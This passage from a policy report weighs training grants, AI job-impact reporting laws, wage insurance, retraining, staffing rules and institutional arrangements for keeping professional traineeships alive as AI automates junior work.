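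*Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report from the American think tank Brookings, sorts proposals on AI and work into four groups. Brakes slow the automation of jobs, though they needn't discourage firms from using AI in other ways. Steers influence what employers and workers choose, for example by rewarding firms that use AI to make their staff more valuable. Buffers reduce the harm to people who lose work or income. Shifts change the role of paid work, for example through a shorter working week or a public share in the wealth that AI companies create.

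The table applies this grouping to the main instruments and adds the part of the problem that each one acts on.

| Instrument | Group | What it acts on | Would it bring back traineeships? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training grants and levies | Steer | The training externality | Yes, if the money reaches beginners |
| Reports on AI and jobs | Informs all four | Missing data | Not directly |
| Wage insurance | Buffer | Lower pay after losing a job | No |
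| Retraining | Buffer | Displacement | Rarely |
| Staffing and practice rules | Brake | Expertise in critical jobs | Yes, where a regulator can enforce them |
| Slower automation | Brake | The pace of change | For a time |
| Public stake in AI companies | Shift | Income | No |

A policy can help workers without helping the skill pipeline. Brookings suggests steering young people towards understaffed jobs that are less vulnerable to AI, such as skilled nursing and the building trades. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a lawyer may do very well, but the legal profession has one fewer beginner. A government that wants enough experienced lawyers in ten years has to influence the firms that train them.

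### Grants and levies for training

In the earlier hiring example, the law firm would lose $10,000 a year by hiring a novice. A grant of that size would make it hire again, at least until better AI reduced the value of the novice's work further. Economists would usually set the grant equal to the training externality, which is $30,000 a year in that example. The firm would then hire whenever the novice's own work was worth more than $5,000 a year, which is exactly when society gains from training her. No government knows these amounts, which differ between firms, so a real grant would be a rough guess.

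A grant also pays for trainees whom firms would have hired anyway. Suppose a profession takes 80 entrants a year without a grant and 100 with a grant of $10,000. If every new trainee qualifies, the government spends $1 million to get 20 more of them, or $50,000 for each extra trainee. If it pays only for places above each firm's recent average, it spends $10,000 for each extra trainee. But then firms that never cut their intake get nothing, and others might cut theirs for a year to lower their average.

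A levy can raise the money from the firms that benefit. In a profession with 3,000 experts and 100 entrants a year, paying $10,000 a year for each trainee's first two years would cost $2 million a year, or about $670 per expert. Firms that hire only lawyers trained elsewhere would also pay.

Britain's apprenticeship levy shows how a levy can fail to reach beginners. Since 2017, large employers have paid 0.5% of their wage bill above £3 million. In the first full year, the number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell by about a quarter, though the government changed the training standards at the same time, which may explain part of the drop. Employers also spent much of the money on advanced courses, often for existing staff. To direct more money to younger beginners, the government stopped funding most people aged 22 or over who start the highest level of apprenticeship from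 January 2026. That level includes the solicitor apprenticeship, so many graduates who want to become lawyers lost their funding. The levy also pays only for courses and assessment, and not for the trainee's wage or the partner's time, which are the costs that stop the law firm from hiring.

The closest precedent for paying those costs is Medicare, the American federal health insurance programme for older people, which gives hospitals billions of dollars a year towards training new doctors. A hospital's decision to train therefore depends less on what a first-year doctor's work earns. But Congress capped the number of places it funds at most hospitals in 1997 and has added few since, so the funding doesn't automatically grow when the country needs more doctors.

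Outside medicine, the United States spends far more public money on university degrees than on apprenticeships. According to Brookings, it also spends much less per person on apprenticeships than other rich countries do. Funded apprenticeships have support in both main parties, though, so they may be easier to expand than most of the alternatives.

### Reports on jobs that firms stop offering

California came close to making employers notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2026 analysis, *SB 951* (2026), explains that lawmakers lacked reliable data on where AI was contributing to layoffs and hiring freezes. The version of the bill then before the committee would have required this notice, a list of the jobs being left empty, and the name of the company that made the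 software.

The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September imposes no such duty. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), it adds questions about AI to a notice that larger employers must already give before a mass layoff (50 or more people within 30 days). On hiring, it only requires the state's employment department to report on AI's effects by January 2028. That report may recommend a notice requirement for employers that stop hiring.

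Thirty trainees a law firm never hired would therefore not appear in any notice. The abandoned duty might not have covered them either, because it applied only when an employer permanently stopped hiring for a position. A firm that cut its intake from 104 to 72, as MinterEllison did, would have had nothing to report.

Employers' own explanations are also unreliable. Since 2025, New York has asked employers whether AI is a reason for a mass layoff, and in the first year none said yes (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Yet employers across the United States publicly blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, about a fifth of all announced cuts. Some may be exaggerating. In a survey that the California committee cites, 59% of hiring managers admitted stressing AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it "plays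 better with stakeholders".

It would be simpler to ask large employers how many beginners they hired in each occupation and leave the cause to researchers. Two pending bills would require some reporting on hiring, but employers would have to judge which changes AI caused. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would require employers with more than 50 staff to report annually, including on new hires and unfilled posts that result from AI, according to a summary by Lin (2026) for the Taiwanese outlet Yam News. The governor had not signed it by late August, when its sponsor urged her to do so in the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). In Congress, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which has not passed, would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter. The reports would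 cover unfilled positions as well as layoffs, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*.

Such reports cost the state little. *SB 951* (2026), by the California Senate Committee on Appropriations, estimated that an earlier version of California's bill would cost the employment department $1.8 million once and at least $400,000 a year. The yearly amount would pay for forty of the $10,000 training grants. The estimate doesn't include employers' costs.

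The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) recommends that statistical agencies follow individual workers over many years and update their surveys and lists of occupations. Long-term records of individuals could show whether people who missed out on a traineeship became lawyers by another route, which can't be learned from counts of new hires or payroll totals.

### Wage insurance and retraining

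When someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one, wage insurance pays part of the difference, usually for a limited time. If a legal assistant who earned $60,000 a year finds work at $44,000, insurance that covers half the gap pays her $8,000 a year.

The United States offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. The economists Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared people just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and by their estimate the programme paid for itself. A randomised Canadian trial of a similar offer in the 1990s found much smaller effects on employment. The American programme has taken no new applicants since 2022, because Congress let it lapse. Brookings reports that Anthropic has proposed some form of wage insurance for workers whom AI displaces.

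Retraining has a more mixed record. In a large randomised evaluation of the main American federal programmes, the research firm Mathematica found that people offered both funded training and help with their job search earned no more after two and a half years than people offered only the help. Many in the second group had found training elsewhere, so the comparison may understate the effect of training. Programmes that select applicants carefully and train them for a particular industry with vacancies have done better. In a review of several randomised trials, Katz and colleagues found that such programmes raised earnings by more than 10%.

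The research organisation Equitable Growth (2026) reviewed six decades of American aid to workers hurt by trade and concluded that help has to arrive fast, match the scale of the job losses and combine good training with income support. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* casts doubt on whether the pilots, grants and tax credits in recent bills could grow quickly enough if AI's effects came faster than those of earlier technologies.

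Neither wage insurance nor retraining does much for the skill pipeline. A graduate rejected for a first job has no previous wage to insure, and a displaced legal assistant who took a law course would need a firm to supervise her first years of practice. Brookings makes the general point that training does not create good jobs by itself.

Unemployment benefits have the same limit, because people usually need past work to qualify. In October 2026, Democratic senators introduced a bill that would let people draw benefits for up to 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, as Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. That could matter a lot in a recession. But unemployment can stay below 5% while a profession stops training people, so this part of the bill might never take effect in the law firm case.

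### Rules on staffing and practice

For jobs where a shortage of skill would put people in danger, governments can directly regulate how the work is done. In 2025 Illinois banned using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. A 2024 California law requires human judgement in sensitive decisions that algorithms help to make, such as whether a health insurer should pay for treatment. States with differing politics have adopted similar laws.

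These rules keep up demand for qualified people, but they don't train any. A rule about training can even make a shortage worse if it applies only to the trainee. In England, nobody can qualify as a solicitor without two years of legal work experience, yet no firm has to offer it. If firms cut their traineeships, the rule keeps out graduates who can't get that experience elsewhere.

A regulator could also require firms to train new lawyers. If careers last thirty years, each firm would have to take on one new trainee a year for every thirty experienced lawyers, or pay another firm to do it. If AI reduced the number of lawyers society needed, the regulator would have to lower the quota, and it might do so too late.

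Firms and their clients would bear most of the cost. Firms could meet the quota without teaching their trainees much, so the regulator would need to test what the trainees had learned, as airline regulators do with pilots.

Unions can negotiate such protections where no regulator exists. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI use after a long strike in 2023. But fewer than 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and Brookings researchers found that the jobs most exposed to AI are among the least unionised.

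Brookings points out that laws requiring human judgement can't protect livelihoods on a large scale, because relatively few people make the decisions those laws cover. That matters less for human oversight. In the earlier example, 750 experts could oversee work that had once needed 3,000, so a rule that preserves their skills might be a good safety measure even though it would be a weak jobs policy.

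### Slowing automation or redirecting it

Governments could also slow automation generally. Bill Gates suggested a tax on robots almost a decade ago, to gain time and pay for retraining. Some state bills would make employers assess the effects of automation before they introduce it, and lawmakers in New York have proposed taxing companies that replace workers or denying those companies subsidies. There are no trials of a general slowdown, so the case for one depends on what people would do with the extra time.

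Suppose a profession normally admits 100 people a year. Once AI takes over junior work, the profession will admit only 50 a year until firms develop a new way to train, which takes five years. If AI arrives now, the profession loses 250 future experts. If the government delays automation by two years and firms start developing the new training at once, the shortfall lasts three years and the loss is 150. But if firms wait until the old work has disappeared to start, the delay only postpones the loss of 250. A delay therefore needs a training programme alongside it. Delaying automation also makes clients wait for cheaper services, such as legal work, and some may go to firms in countries without such limits.

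Labour policy could steer how firms use AI rather than when they use it. The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skill and expertise more valuable. It also calls for the tax system to stop favouring machines over workers. In a law firm, software that explains to a trainee why a clause is risky would fit the definition better than software that reviews the contract without her. Governments could encourage the first kind through what they buy. A ministry that hires law firms could require a trainee on every large case and cover the extra cost in the fee. That would work only for firms that want public contracts, and the trainee might have little to do.

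### How the work is divided now

**United Kingdom.** Britain has built an institution for AI's economic effects alongside its safety institute. In January 2026 it launched an AI and the Future of Work Unit, with advisers from business and trade unions (Markson, 2026, *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*). The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) acknowledged that the evidence did not yet clearly answer many of the most important policy questions. In June the unit became part of a larger AI Economics Institute, which belongs to the Treasury and the technology department.

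The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes the institute, chaired by Simon Johnson, as modelled on the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems. The new institute recruits outside specialists and works with some autonomy. It studies jobs, productivity and growth but does not set policy, so other departments still decide about apprenticeships and benefits. More than 20 large companies have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work, and LinkedIn supplies figures on hiring and skills.

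The two fields already overlap a little. *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot study that the AI Security Institute ran with the Future of Work Unit on how much AI speeds up common tasks. The Institute also supplies part of the secretariat for the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, which covers labour market effects but makes no policy recommendations.

British ministers also want the country to adopt AI faster than any other G7 member, according to the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026). That aim could conflict with this research. Faster adoption doesn't have to reduce training, but if an institute found that it was doing so, the departments that run the institute would not welcome the finding.

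**United States.** In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it mainly towards national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Labor Department handles employment statistics and training programmes. No law yet requires the two to work together on AI.

A bipartisan bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would bring AI safety and labour policy closer together. According to Senator Hickenlooper's office, the Labor Department would develop a way to measure and forecast AI's effects on work with the Census Bureau, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST. According to Congress.wiki's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, NIST and the Commerce Department would run competitions to develop tests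 of which work tasks AI can do, and the Labor Department would list occupations for closer study. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, the bill would also let the government hire up to 20 AI experts under special rules and would authorise $3 million to help local agencies use the forecasts. A Senate subcommittee discussed the bill in July 2026, but it is not law.

**European Union.** The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, while another part of the Commission handles employment. The EU has weak powers over training because its treaties let it help fund and coordinate vocational training but forbid it to harmonise national laws on the subject. The AI Office could ask a developer how it had assessed a risk to society, but only a national government or regulator could require a law firm to train anyone. EU law already requires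 employers to give reasons for mass redundancies, but, as in California, that duty does not cover jobs that firms stop offering.

### What AI developers contribute

AI developers can see which tasks people give to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of this information. But each company sees only its own users. Its records may show that a law firm partner used the model to review a contract in four minutes, but not that the firm once employed a trainee to do that work.

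Access to this information depends largely on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to work with Britain's AI Economics Institute and share insights about how people use AI, but their joint statement does not list specific data they must provide. The American PREPARE Act would also rely on companies to share information voluntarily.

Developers also pay for economic research and propose policies. In June 2026 Anthropic published an economic policy framework that includes wage insurance and a capital account for every American. OpenAI had earlier described a public wealth fund, without endorsing specific proposals. These ideas could protect incomes if AI displaced many workers, but they would not give the law firm a reason to train graduates to run cases.

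The third way AI companies can contribute is through the design of their products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each introduced a learning mode in 2025 that guides users with questions and hints before giving an answer. Anthropic's version for programmers leaves some pieces of code for the user to write. The Turkish classroom experiment suggests that this kind of design can prevent the loss of learning that an ordinary chatbot causes. However, a trainee with a close deadline has a strong reason to switch the mode off. An employer could lock it on for half of its trainees during part of each week, then test all the trainees without AI a year later to see if it had helped.

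Several people worry about how independent this policy work is. Brookings notes that large technology companies have become much more eager to be associated with solutions. The SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) comes from a group on AI and work that plans to recommend public policies. It names Chan Park, OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada, alongside a former commerce secretary. It makes sense for such a group to consult AI companies, because they know things it needs, but they also have an interest in recommendations that make taxpayers, rather than the companies, pay for the disruption.

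Developers' forecasts may be the most serious problem. A developer that is raising money gains if investors believe its models will soon do the work of senior professionals. If a government believed such a forecast and the forecast was wrong, the government could let a profession stop training people it would later need. Governments can reduce this danger by having a public body test the models and by comparing developers' data with payroll records, which developers don't control.

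### Who should be in charge

Safety bodies know well what AI can do, often including models that aren't yet public, but they have no power over wages, qualifications or training places. If they took on the whole problem, the same staff would have to cover both slow and urgent work, and a model that could help to make a weapon would nearly always take priority over a fall in trainee numbers. One warning sign would be an institute that postponed its count of new trainees whenever a major model appeared. Another would be an institute that repeatedly reported on how fast people work with AI but never on what they can do without it, because speed is easier to test.

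Labour bodies have most of the powers needed to address the problem, and they know employers, unions and training providers. If they handled it alone, they would probably have trouble judging how many experts society will need. In the hiring example, a year of training gains society $20,000 if experienced lawyers keep their present value, but loses $10,000 if AI halves it. Training is therefore worthwhile if the chance of the first outcome is more than one in three. A labour ministry can estimate the two amounts, but it has no special knowledge of how likely each outcome is.

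Senator Jim Banks, the PREPARE Act's sponsor, complained at the July hearing that official statistics too often fail to show how the tasks in an occupation are changing, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). If labour bodies were failing, they would probably fund courses in tasks that AI already did well, or be repeatedly surprised by what new models could do. They might also report success because most graduates had found jobs, even though tests with planted errors showed that fewer young professionals could tell when an AI was wrong.

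The third arrangement divides the work between a safety body and a labour body according to what each does best. The safety body tests which tasks AI can do, forecasts how that will change and collects usage data from developers. The labour body combines this with hiring figures and decides on grants, quotas or retraining. The PREPARE Act would create a similar arrangement in the United States, and Britain's new institute could connect the two bodies there. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* similarly recommends monitoring AI's effects while strengthening society's ability to adapt to rapid change.

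This arrangement could fail because each side might consider its job done once it has passed on a report. The safety body would publish a forecast, the labour ministry would acknowledge it without acting, and the number of traineeships would keep falling. Outsiders could detect this by checking how many forecasts led to a decision within, say, six months. They could also check whether the two bodies used the same list of occupations, since a forecast about "legal tasks" is hard to apply to trainee solicitors. If a developer stopped sharing data after an unwelcome finding, that would show the arrangement depended too much on goodwill.

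A shared arrangement still seems the best of the three, because the people who can forecast AI's abilities can rarely pay for traineeships. Each profession needs one named body with a duty to respond when entry to the profession falls below an agreed level. For lawyers, that could be the professional regulator, with money from the labour ministry. Forecasts also have to reach that body quickly, because if models improve every few months, an annual forecast that takes another year to reach a budget will be out of date before anyone acts on it.

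In a few occupations, though, a safety body has good reason to set the standard of skill itself and test whether people meet it, because the work protects directly against catastrophes. Examples are the researchers who check AI systems inside the companies that build them and the engineers who defend power grids against AI-assisted attacks. The safety body would still need universities and employers to train these people, since an institute that tests models does not run degree courses or employ thousands of junior engineers.
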